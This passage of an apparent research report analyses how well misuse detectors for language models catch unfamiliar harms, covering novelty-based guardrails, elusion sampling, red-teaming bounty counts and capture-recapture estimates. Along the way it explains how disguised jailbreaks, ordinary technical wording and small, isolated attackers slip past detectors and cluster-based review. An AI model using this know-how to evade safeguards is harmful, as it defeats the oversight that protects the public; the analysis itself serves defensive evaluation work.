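| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 10% |

The training data contain only harmless requests, so they are the same in both rows, and collecting more won't help the algorithm choose. Harmful and legitimate dual-use requests overlap in this way almost by definition. A developer worried about a catastrophe can still decide to flag the wording whatever the error rate, but the detector will then flag every legitimate user who needs that wording.

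*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same work, shows that detection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown inputs never overlap. Roughly, a model of limited size can't draw a boundary tight enough to exclude every place where an unknown class might lie. For standard neural networks, detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of requests of limited length is finite, but far too large for that to help.

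These theorems rule out a general guarantee, though a detector may still do well on a particular harm. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can succeed under narrower conditions, such as when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both subject and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard, which lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. However, a developer still can't tell how much data it needs for a harm it hasn't encountered.

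### Unusual requests and harmful requests

Ganguly and colleagues argue for detecting misuse by its novelty. They claim that legitimate requests occupy a fairly compact region of an embedding space, and that attacks must leave this region to exploit a model's weaknesses. If they are right, a developer who models safe use well would not need a list of harms.

Ganguly and colleagues trained their detector on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. At a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe texts on one offensive-language benchmark and 3.5% on another, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the best existing detectors. But the harmful texts in these benchmarks are social media posts, while the safe texts came from collections of instructions to chatbots, so a detector could do well by distinguishing posts from instructions. Ganguly and colleagues also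 report a 75% reduction in wrongful refusals on a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. That is useful evidence about false alarms, but a dual-use detector also has to catch harmful prompts that sound harmless.

Novelty scores work well on attacks with an unusual form. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a detector that scores a prompt's novelty by its Mahalanobis distance to the safe or unsafe training prompts, whichever is smaller. They tested it on 1,050 harmful prompts disguised in ten ways, including ciphers, role-play and translation into Zulu, and on 954 prompts in plain English. The detector flagged 95.5% of the disguised prompts as novel, with a precision of 96.8%.

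A detector does well on this test by detecting disguise. Of the 954 plain prompts, 640 were unsafe, and the novelty score was supposed to rate them as familiar. The detector had also been trained on 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection, so disguised prompts were not a new type of input for it.

As with other detectors, most of the requests that a novelty score flags will be false alarms when the harm is rare. People ask every day about new products, news events and obscure hobbies, which can all be far from the training data.

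Dual-use harms can closely resemble a detector's training data. A detector needs harmless examples about pathogens and toxins so that it doesn't flag legitimate biology questions. But a weapons request that uses the same vocabulary will be similar to those examples, which lowers its novelty score and can make a new biological harm harder to detect.

### Asking a model whether its list is complete

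Another approach is to give a language model a list of harm categories and ask whether a harmful item fits any of them. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to do this for text and images. During training, they randomly removed categories from the list in the prompt. If the right category was missing, the model had to detect its absence and suggest a name for the category.

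For the test, they removed half the categories at random and measured how well the model identified items that no longer had a place on the list. They report F1, the standard form of the F-measure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The table compares ProGuard's scores with those of two general models from the same period, using Yu and colleagues' own list of categories.

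| Model | Text | Text with images | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGuard 7B | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.7 | 43.0 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.1 | 30.4 | 15.0 |

The general models tended to force items into categories that didn't fit. ProGuard did better, and scored 63 to 68 with four other lists. However, if half the items belonged to removed categories, a model that always answered "not on the list" would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7. It would beat ProGuard's text score if about 40% or more of the items belonged to removed categories. Yu and colleagues don't report this baseline.

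The test also differs from detecting a new harm. Yu and colleagues removed categories from the list in the prompt but not from the training data, so the model had been trained on examples of them. Every item in the test was already known to be unsafe, so the model had to identify harms that weren't on the list, which is easier than detecting an unfamiliar harm among ordinary requests.

### Three new harms in Sangfor's traffic

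The best evidence from a working system comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a guardrail, its term for a detector that screens requests and answers. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, followed the product from its release on 30 March 2026 through six rounds of retraining. Three rounds dealt with new disguises for familiar harms. The other three dealt with harm categories that the guardrail had never learned:

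- **Territorial misinformation** puts a false claim about sovereignty inside a trivial question. One example asks about hot pot in Chongqing and describes the city as a South Korean municipality.
- **Physical-harm misinformation** gives dangerous safety advice in a confident tone, such as turning on an exhaust fan during a gas leak.
- **Gambling facilitation** coaches or promotes gambling. One user asked which betting system was "more scientific" for a dice game.

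None of these examples looks like an attack. The table shows F1 on test sets that Ming and colleagues drew mainly from production traffic. The last row is calculated from the number of harmful and harmless cases in each set.

| Detector | Territorial misinformation | Physical-harm misinformation | Gambling facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sangfor's guardrail at release | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 |
| The version just before training on the category | 24.6 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
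| The version trained on the category | 99.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| AdaptiveGuard | 18.8 | 70.1 | 86.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B, without retraining | 10.6 | 88.8 | 84.2 |
| A detector that flags everything | 69.4 | 82.1 | 64.2 |

At release, the guardrail caught 152 of the 357 harmful gambling requests (42.6%) and wrongly flagged 71 of the 399 harmless ones. It scored lower on all three categories than a detector that flags everything.

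The second row is effectively a held-out-category test on a production detector. The guardrail's gambling score rose by less than eight points over three rounds of training on other threats, including two new harm categories, then by almost 39 points in the round that covered gambling. Training on other new harms did little to help the guardrail detect gambling.

Each round started with a written description of the threat and at least 30 examples confirmed by Sangfor's security staff. Language models expanded these into about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. The system kept every example that the current guardrail got wrong or was unsure about, plus a sample of the easy ones. It then trained a new version on these and all the earlier data. A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. After the gambling round, the guardrail caught 353 of the 357 harmful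 requests and flagged 6 of the 399 harmless ones.

These results show how quickly a developer can close a gap once it has confirmed examples. The starting scores are a less reliable guide to performance on ordinary traffic, because Ming and colleagues built the test sets largely from cases the guardrail had missed or wrongly flagged. The set for physical-harm misinformation is also small, with 128 harmful and 56 harmless cases. YuFeng-XGuard, a detector from another developer, handled two of the three categories fairly well without retraining, so a category can be new to one detector but not to another.

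The comparison with AdaptiveGuard tests novelty detection more directly, because AdaptiveGuard retrains only when its novelty score marks inputs as unusual. On territorial and physical-harm misinformation, it marked no inputs as unusual and so did not retrain. On the other four threats, it marked only 20–60% of the examples as novel. Ming and colleagues then gave it the full set of training examples for those threats, so the 86.4 it scored on gambling relied on more examples than its own novelty detection would have supplied. Some gambling requests were marked as novel even though such requests are worded like ordinary traffic, so ordinary wording doesn't always prevent a new subject from being detected.

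### Harms that never form a cluster

Sangfor also has a discovery rule for harms that nobody has named:

1. Convert each conversation into an embedding.
2. Calculate its average cosine distance to the 10 nearest training examples.
3. Keep the conversation if its score is above the 99th percentile of the scores that training examples get when compared with one another.
4. Group the conversations it has kept into clusters of similar ones.
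5. Send each cluster of at least 30 to the security staff, who decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise.

The rule measures meaning instead of surface form, so it could in principle detect a new subject such as gambling. But Ming and colleagues don't report how many new categories it found or missed. They write that "such gaps surface mainly through deployment customers", citing a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through. The study is therefore strong evidence for fast retraining, but very weak evidence that the rule can find new categories automatically.

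A threshold at the 99th percentile sends 1% of traffic forward only if that traffic resembles the training data. Yang and colleagues set their threshold at the same percentile of a different score, and their precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts.

The minimum cluster size is a more serious problem for rare harms. Suppose 40% of requests for any new harm pass the novelty threshold, and all of them fall into one cluster.

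| Who attempts the harm | Requests | Requests past the threshold | Sent to reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 gamblers, 2 requests each | 2,000 | 800 | Yes |
| 5 attackers, 10 requests each | 50 | 20 | No |
| 1 attacker, 25 requests | 25 | 10 | No |

The single attacker would escape review even if every request passed the threshold. A better embedding model can't fix this, because the rule discards any group of fewer than 30, no matter how novel or dangerous its contents are.

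Clustering can also hide harmful requests in a group that does reach reviewers. If 20 weapons requests fall into a cluster with 4,980 students' biology questions, a reviewer who reads 30 at random has an 11% chance of seeing any of them. A reviewer who sees none would probably record the cluster as a harmless change in traffic.

Lowering the minimum cluster size gives reviewers more work. If 10,000 conversations pass the threshold, they can form at most 333 clusters of 30 or more. With a minimum of 5, they could form up to 2,000 clusters, and with no minimum, reviewers might have to consider all 10,000 conversations separately. A developer could drop the minimum just for conversations on dangerous subjects, but someone would have to name those subjects in advance.

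The harms in Sangfor's study are milder than weapons development and easier to discover in this way. Many people gamble or repeat false claims, and they have little reason to hide it from a chatbot. A business customer may notice the gap and complain. Someone developing a weapon has good reason to use ordinary scientific language, and if the attacker is the customer, nobody will report the gap.

Collecting novel conversations over a longer period would let smaller groups reach the minimum, but it would delay the response. If a new harm produced two requests a week, they would take 15 weeks to form a cluster of 30. OpenAI's threat modelling suggests that a biological attacker would need a model's help for weeks or months, so reviewers might not see the cluster until the attacker had finished.

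## How much unflagged traffic must be reviewed to bound the misses?

A random sample of unflagged traffic gives every request the same chance of selection, however ordinary or isolated it is, whereas a clustering rule discards any harmful request that has too few others like it. Experts read the sample and count the harmful requests, which gives an upper bound on how many the detector missed. The sample has to be very large when the harm is rare.

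### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers already use this method. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents for those relevant to the case. They use keywords or software to pick out the likely ones, and the rest form the "null set". In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the null set, and the share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate. The law firm Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a case where the court ruled such a test reasonable and proportional.

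According to court documents on FindLaw from a 2023 dispute between O2COOL and Deal Genius, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found 2 that it should have handed over. This elusion rate of 0.08% implies about 490 such documents in the whole null set, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 1,800.

When harmful requests are rare, a detector can have both a low elusion rate and low recall. If one request in a million is harmful, a detector that never flags anything has an elusion rate of one in a million and a recall of zero. To estimate recall, the tester has to compare the estimated number of misses with the number of harmful requests the detector caught.

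*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents reviewers have already judged. For a misuse detector, this means rereading some flagged requests, because reviewers may have cleared a harmful one by mistake.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a share *p* of unflagged requests is harmful, and reviewers read *n* of them at random. Each request has a probability of 1 − *p* of being harmless, so the probability that all *n* are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, set this probability to 5%:

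(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3 ÷ *n*, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urge surgeons to remember the rule when reading reports of zero complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%.

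Suppose a model receives ten million requests in a month. Its detector flags 5,000, and reviewers read them all and find 6 that are harmful. They also read 10,000 of the 9,995,000 unflagged requests and find none that are harmful. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the miss rate of 3 in 10,000, which allows about 3,000 misses. Recall could therefore be as low as 6 ÷ 3,006, or 0.2%.

The clean sample also barely distinguishes a fairly good detector from a bad one. Reviewers would have a 99.4% chance of finding nothing if the detector had missed 6 requests, and a 90% chance if it had missed 100.

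A developer might reply that 3,000 misses is implausible because so few people want such a weapon. It can include that belief in the calculation as a prior, a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data. Winkler, Smith and Fryback discuss this approach in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Suppose the developer chooses an exponential distribution with an average of one miss per million unflagged requests. The 95% limit on the miss rate becomes:

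3 ÷ (1,000,000 + 10,000)

This allows only about 30 misses, but almost all of the improvement comes from the prior, which has the same weight as a million clean requests, while the reviewers read 10,000.

### Showing that recall is at least 50%

The detector caught 6 harmful requests, so its recall is at least 50% if it missed no more than 6. The reviewers therefore have to rule out 7 or more misses.

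The rule of three treats each reading as a fresh draw from the same traffic, but reviewers never read the same request twice. This matters once they read a large share of the traffic. Suppose there are *K* misses among *N* unflagged requests, and reviewers read *n* of them. One particular miss stays out of the sample with probability (*N* − *n*) ÷ *N*. If it does, another stays out with probability (*N* − *n* − 1) ÷ (*N* − 1), and so on for all *K*. When *K* is small, these fractions are almost equal, so:

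probability that the sample contains no misses ≈ (1 − *n* ÷ *N*)^*K*

Setting this to 5% with *K* = 7 gives:

*n* ÷ *N* = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) = 0.348

Reviewers must read 34.8% of the unflagged requests, or about 3.5 million, without finding a harmful one. The rule of three would give 4.3 million. The table applies the same formula to other targets.

| Recall to be shown | Misses to rule out | Unflagged requests to read without finding harm |
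|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 595 or more | 50,000 |
| At least 10% | 55 or more | 530,000 |
| At least 50% | 7 or more | 3.5 million |
| At least 75% | 3 or more | 6.3 million |
| 100% | 1 or more | 9.5 million |

At one minute each, reading 3.5 million requests would take 29 people a year. Even then, a fairly good detector would probably fail the test. If it had missed only 3 requests, its recall would be 67%, but the reviewers would have a 28% chance of finding none of them.

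The result also applies only to that month. Even if the developer knew that the detector had caught 6 harmful requests and missed 6, its recall on similar future traffic could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%.

The test is more practical for more common harms. If the detector had caught 600 harmful requests instead of 6, reviewers could show a recall of at least 50% by reading about 50,000 clean requests.

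### Reading more where scores are high

OpenAI worked on a milder version of this problem when it built an early moderation system for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. They needed more examples than random sampling could supply, so they used active learning, in which the current detector helps choose what people label next. They scored a large random sample of traffic and drew from it in three ways:

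- at random
- from texts that scored above a threshold
- from texts that scored closest to 0.5, where the detector was least certain

In one experiment, about 2,000 texts per round were chosen from 500,000. About 40% of the chosen texts had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of texts picked at random. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the chosen texts and 0.03% of the random ones, or about 13 texts in 2,000 compared with fewer than one. The detector trained on the chosen texts also improved more than one trained on random samples.

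Active learning is good for training, but it favours harmful traffic to which the current detector gives borderline scores. A threat that the detector confidently scores as harmless can enter only through the random part of the sample, where it is as hard to find as it would be without active learning.

A tester can still measure recall from such a sample by weighting each harmful request by the inverse of its chance of selection, as with propensity scores in PU learning. This works only if the tester knows those chances. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks, which test its models' answers, from production cases chosen for their difficulty, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

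In the ten-million-request example, suppose the tester separates the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests from the other 9,895,000. The tester guesses that one in 1,000 of the high-scoring requests is harmful, and that one in ten million of the rest is. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for dividing the reading most efficiently. For recall, each unflagged request's chance of selection should be proportional to the square root of its probability of being harmful. A high-scoring request should then be 100 times as likely to be read as a low-scoring one, so each group gets about half of the 10,000 readings.

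| | 10,000 readings at random | 5,000 readings in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the reviewers can expect to find | 0.1 | 5 |
| Misses still possible among low-scoring requests if reviewers find none there | about 3,000 | about 5,900 |

If reviewers read one in 20 requests in the high-scoring group and find 5 harmful ones, each stands for 20, so the detector missed about 100. The 95% interval for the number missed is roughly 30 to 230, which means recall is probably no higher than 16%, so a small amount of review is enough to show that the detector is poor.

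The same approach can't show with few readings that a detector is good, because it leaves fewer readings for the low-scoring requests. If the tester's guess was wrong and those requests contain 99 more misses, the 5,000 readings would have only a 5% chance of including any of them.

Poms and colleagues go further and at first exclude low-scoring items altogether. Their method, designed for image categories that make up at most 0.1% of a collection, alternates between labelling a few of the highest-scoring images and using the labels to correct the classifier's scores. Each round, it widens the range of scores it draws from. With as few as 100 labels, it estimated F1 with a standard error of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the misuse example, after five rounds and 310 labels, it would still be drawing from the top 90,000 requests, less than 1% of the traffic.

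They acknowledge that this can undersample misses but consider the bias slight, because images of a rare category usually score high. That assumption is reasonable for photographs of rare animals, but people seeking weapons may deliberately word their requests to get low scores.

### Active testing

Active testing chooses which items to label so that a few labels give a precise estimate of a classifier's performance. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, derived the best selection rule for estimating a classifier's overall error rate:

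chance of selection ∝ √[(1 − 2*R*) × (1 − confidence) + *R*²]

*R* is the error rate that the classifier's own probabilities imply, and "confidence" is the probability it gives to its verdict on the item. If *R* is one in 10,000, a request that the classifier rates 50% likely to be harmful is about 700 times as likely to be selected as one it rates 99.9999% likely to be harmless.

In a test on spam filtering, 70 emails selected by this rule gave about as accurate an estimate as 200 chosen at random. But one type of classifier made some mistakes with extreme confidence. The rule rarely selected those mistakes, and random sampling gave better estimates for that type.

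Sawade and colleagues also found that their confidence interval shrinks to a single point when the selected items contain no errors, because the estimated variance is then zero. A tester who finds no misses would therefore report a miss rate of zero with no margin of error. The rule of three avoids this mistake.

In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) rely less on the classifier's own confidence. They train a separate model, called a surrogate, to predict which items the classifier will get wrong, and select more of those items. On image datasets, this needed between a quarter and a half as many labels as random sampling.

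A surrogate helps most when it makes different mistakes from the classifier. In one experiment, selecting images by the classifier's own uncertainty worked worse than selecting them at random, and selecting them with a simpler type of model worked best. On a harder dataset, the classifier underestimated some of its errors by orders of magnitude, but a group of separately trained models identified most of those errors.

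A developer could similarly score its unflagged traffic with another company's detector and then read the requests on which the two detectors disagree. This could find many misses that the developer's own detector scores low. It won't find misses that both detectors score low, which may include well-disguised requests.

Kossen and colleagues give every item a nonzero minimum chance of selection. But if that minimum is one in 10,000 and the detector has missed 6 requests that both models score as ordinary, the chance of reading at least one of them is 0.06%. Even a fourfold reduction would leave about 870,000 of the 3.5 million readings, and a reduction measured on images may not hold for a harm this rare.

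### Leads and planted cases

Once reviewers confirm that a flagged request is harmful, they can often find misses faster by reading everything else the account sent than by choosing requests by score. Suppose the 6 flagged requests confirmed as harmful came from three accounts that also sent 2,000 unflagged requests, and 40 of those are harmful. Recall is then at most 6 ÷ 46, or 13%.

This search starts from a flag, so it can't find an attacker whose requests all score low. It may also miss an attacker's other accounts unless something links them.

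Tips from outside, such as a police inquiry or a warning from another company, don't depend on the detector. If tips lead to 10 harmful requests unrelated to each other and the detector had flagged 4 of them, its recall on requests of that kind is about 40%, with a 95% interval of 12–74%. But attackers careful enough to evade the detector may also avoid attracting attention elsewhere.

Testers can also plant harmful requests written by experts, sending them from test accounts that look like ordinary ones and counting how many the detector flags. If it flags all of 59 planted requests, its recall on requests like these is at least 95% with 95% confidence, because a detector with 95% recall would flag all 59 only about 5% of the time. Planting requests also tests the live system around the detector, including its thresholds and request routing, which a laboratory test might leave out.

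Planting 59 requests takes far less work than reading 3.5 million but, like other tests that use written cases, it can't show whether the detector misses approaches the experts didn't think of.

Planted cases can also show what share of harmful requests reviewers overlook. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the planted cases and find no other harmful requests in a sample of 10,000, the upper bound on misses is about 3,700 instead of 3,000.

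### Sampling under privacy rules

An elusion test requires someone to read requests that have given no cause for suspicion, which privacy rules are meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a policy, in effect since June 2026, that requires business customers that previously had no data stored to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days when they use its most capable models. Anthropic says it needs to compare requests because some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, are visible only across many requests.

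Anthropic gives an automated flag as just one example of what lets its staff read stored conversations, so it may also allow random sampling, though it doesn't describe any. A large sample would also be hard to review within the 30-day limit. At one request a minute, reading 3.5 million requests in a month would take about 340 full-time reviewers.

Some traffic is never stored, so reviewers can't sample it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible customers can temporarily use models such as Claude Fable 5.2 without data retention for their internal business applications. A sample of stored traffic can't bound the number of misses in the traffic from those applications.

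OpenAI keeps logs from its developer platform for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content excluded. It has two further arrangements for customers who would otherwise be excluded:

- **Private Retention** stores the content in encrypted form and bars people from reading it unless the law requires them to.
- **Safety Retention** lets people read content, but only if a classifier has marked it as a potential violation. Reviewers can use this content to measure precision but not to find misses.

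OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and "a sample of requests" from one service, the Decisions API, for automated safety review. This resembles an elusion test, except that software reviews the sample instead of people. OpenAI doesn't say how it chooses the sample.

An automated reviewer could read all ten million requests, which would remove the sampling problem. The developer would then need to know the reviewer's own recall, which is just as hard to measure as the detector's. If the reviewer recognises half of the misses and finds none in a sample of 10,000, there could still be about 6,000 misses in the full traffic, instead of 3,000 with a perfect reviewer. If the same disguises fool both the detector and the reviewer, the reviewer will find nothing, however many requests it reads.

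Customers could run elusion tests themselves, since the developer needs only the number of requests they read and the number they found harmful. In the system that Anthropic is developing with business customers, the customer's staff who review flags could also read a random sample of the unflagged traffic. If 100 customers each had 100,000 of the ten million requests and read 10,000 of them without finding harm, their combined results would put an upper bound of about 28 on the misses. However, this bound depends on honest reports, and a customer seeking a weapon would report finding nothing.

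## What does expert red-teaming reveal about undiscovered failures?

Red-teamers attempt misuse themselves, so they can find failures that reviewers of live traffic would miss because nobody has attempted that misuse yet. They produce a list of confirmed failures and a record of how many queries or hours they spent finding them. If the developer keeps the transcripts, it also gains labelled examples.

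Each confirmed failure proves that a way around the detector exists, but estimating how many others remain is much harder. Red-teaming also does not measure false alarms, because none of the participants are scientists asking legitimate questions.

### What counts as a failure

In the programme Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants got a list of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and access to a model protected by classifiers. They looked for a single approach that would make the model answer as many of the questions as possible. Language models graded the answers against a rubric for each question, built from an unprotected model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unprotected model's. An attack that passed on six or more questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

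These thresholds affect the count. An attack that scored 45% on all eight questions would not count, and neither would one that produced perfect answers to five, even though a real attacker might need only one answer.

An attack that gets past a detector may also make the model less competent, so counting every missed attack as dangerous can overstate the risk. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kinds that had beaten their older classifiers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Testers should therefore record separately whether the detector missed an exchange and whether the answer was useful.

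If red-teamers have an open brief to look for harms that no one has named yet, the graders have no rubric and must decide case by case what counts as a harm.

### Who searches, and for what reward

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low. It adds that results can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they have and whether the model can use tools.

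Evidence from software security suggests that which flaws are found depends on who is looking. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) studied security flaws in Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser. Flaws reported by outsiders differed significantly from those reported by the project's own staff, and the flaws that attackers exploited differed from both. If the same holds for misuse detectors, even a team of both staff and outsiders will miss some of the flaws attackers use.

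Pay also affects which failures red-teamers look for. Anthropic offered a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign, and scaled the reward by the number of questions answered. It later raised the reward for attacks that worked on every question and cut it for narrower ones. That probably helps to find the worst failures, but it gives people less reason to report the others, so the number of reported failures could fall without any change in the detector. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a larger offer of $300,000 in prize money for ways to jailbreak models from leading companies.

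### Anthropic's counts

Cunningham and colleagues tested four successive systems. The first was the older pair of classifiers, and the second was the exchange classifier. The third put a small exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The fourth and final system replaced the small classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activations. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts.

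| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The intervals assume a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events that occur independently and at a constant rate. For the exchange classifier, the upper limit is the rate that would produce an average of 7.2 vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. At that rate, red-teamers would have had a 2.5% chance of finding 2 or fewer.

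The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older pair, but the intervals overlap almost completely. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the combined queries, so if the two systems were equally hard to beat, it should have accounted for about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities. The chance of 2 or fewer would be 25%. Testers would need about 1.7 million queries on each system to have an 80% chance of confirming a real difference of this size at the 5% level (one-sided).

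Comparing the older pair with the final system gives a similar probability, 15%. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older pair, the chance of a count this low would be about 4.5%, which is modest evidence of an improvement.

The comparison also mixes changes in the detector with changes in the exercise. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants test questions and rubrics, and changed the rewards, including paying less for narrow attacks. The test questions and rubrics should help red-teamers and make a system look worse, while the lower pay could make it look better. The protected model changed too, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little when comparing the first two systems.

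Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because one skilled person may find several related vulnerabilities, and then the discoveries aren't independent. If four people found all 13 vulnerabilities in the older pair, for example, the result would depend heavily on whether those four happened to join.

### Why effort is not a sample of attackers

The number of queries is a poor measure of red-teaming effort. The final system's red-teamers sent 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute, which suggests that software sent many of them. Thousands of minor variations on a bad idea count as much as thousands of good ideas, so a developer could lower its vulnerability rate by recruiting people who send more bad queries.

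Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people using the free access for something else. The count therefore depends partly on the detector. A stricter detector refuses more queries, so more participants pass the filter, the query count rises, and the rate per query falls.

Hours better reflect an attacker's effort, but nobody measured them directly. Sharma and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's earlier programme, divided time into short periods and counted those in which a participant was active. They chose the period length that best matched the total to the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. Their 99.9% interval for the whole programme was 3,241 to 7,417 hours. Cunningham and colleagues used the same method to estimate the 1,736 hours.

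The time that a successful attack took can also understate the effort needed to find a vulnerability. The person who found the final system's one vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it, but the whole group spent 1,736 hours searching. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, accounts for failed searches with survival analysis, the method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. A search that fails after 40 strategies counts as "more than 40", whereas an average over the successes would leave it out.

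No participant found an attack on the final system that passed on all eight questions. By the rule of three, 1,736 hours without such a "universal" attack rule out a rate above about one per 580 hours, but only for people with similar skills, tools and incentives. For example, the bounty programme found no universal attack on the two-stage system in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the programme found several. Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools, but a well-funded attacker could supply both.

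To turn a red-team result into a risk estimate, a developer also needs to assume how hard attackers will try. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates attacks over time and takes the number of attempts and the distribution of effort as separate inputs. If universal attacks on the final system do take an average of 580 hours each, five attackers who spend 10 hours each together have an 8% chance of finding at least one, and five who spend 100 hours each have a 58% chance. The simulation also includes a date on which somebody publishes a universal attack, after which other attackers progress as if the safeguards were gone. The typical attacker's skill therefore matters less than that of the most skilled attacker who shares their work.

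### Estimating what remains from the overlap between teams

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have adapted this "capture-recapture" method to estimate how many bugs remain undiscovered. A 2015 USENIX article by Geer traces the idea to a 1993 paper on design reviews. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* explains that when two groups search independently, their finds overlap more if there are fewer bugs to find.

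Suppose one red team finds 12 failures and another finds 10, with 4 in common. The first team found 4 of the second team's 10, so it seems to find about 40% of all failures. If 12 is 40% of the total, there are 30:

total ≈ first team's failures × second team's failures ÷ failures in common = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Together, the teams have found 18 different failures, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. A standard correction for small counts lowers the estimated total from about 30 to about 28, with a 95% interval from the 18 already found to about 41.

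The overlap is hard to count because someone has to judge whether two findings are the same failure. If a grader decides that one of the four shared failures is two different ones, the overlap falls to three and the estimate rises to 40.

A worse problem arises if both teams look in the same places. The estimate of 30 may be correct for the kinds of attack both teams tried, but it would be the same if another 70 failures were in areas neither team considered. The method also underestimates the total when some failures are easier than others for both teams to find. Suppose there are 100 failures, 10 easy to find and 90 hard, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each easy one and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 12.5 failures, with 6.6 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 24.

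Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from all of several incomplete logs, in a setting where the true total was known. In the main live experiment, combining two activity logs with a record of the system's final state produced a 95% interval that contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. These figures exclude 23 other runs that had data problems. With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

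Theodoro also simulated log losses that broke the method's assumptions. When the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that the final-state record couldn't show, the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so an analyst would have had no warning from the result.

Two red teams that share training, tools and online forums resemble the two activity logs. A developer would learn more from a source that finds failures in a different way, such as investigations of real accounts. For rare harms, though, investigators may have too few cases to produce any overlap.

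If shared methods and easy failures are the main problems, the estimate will tend to be too low, so a developer can treat it as a rough minimum. A large estimate is then a good reason to delay a release, but a small one is weak evidence of safety. If the teams divide the work between them, however, their findings overlap less than those of independent teams would, and the estimate is too high.

### Extrapolating from near misses

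Attempts that fail to elicit a harmful response can also help forecast failures. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a request that it refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in a single test, even though its "elicitation probability", the chance that the model complies, is 0.01%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability for many requests and forecasts the highest value that will appear when users send many more.

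They find that the highest probability among *n* requests, *p*(*n*), roughly follows a power law:

−ln *p*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

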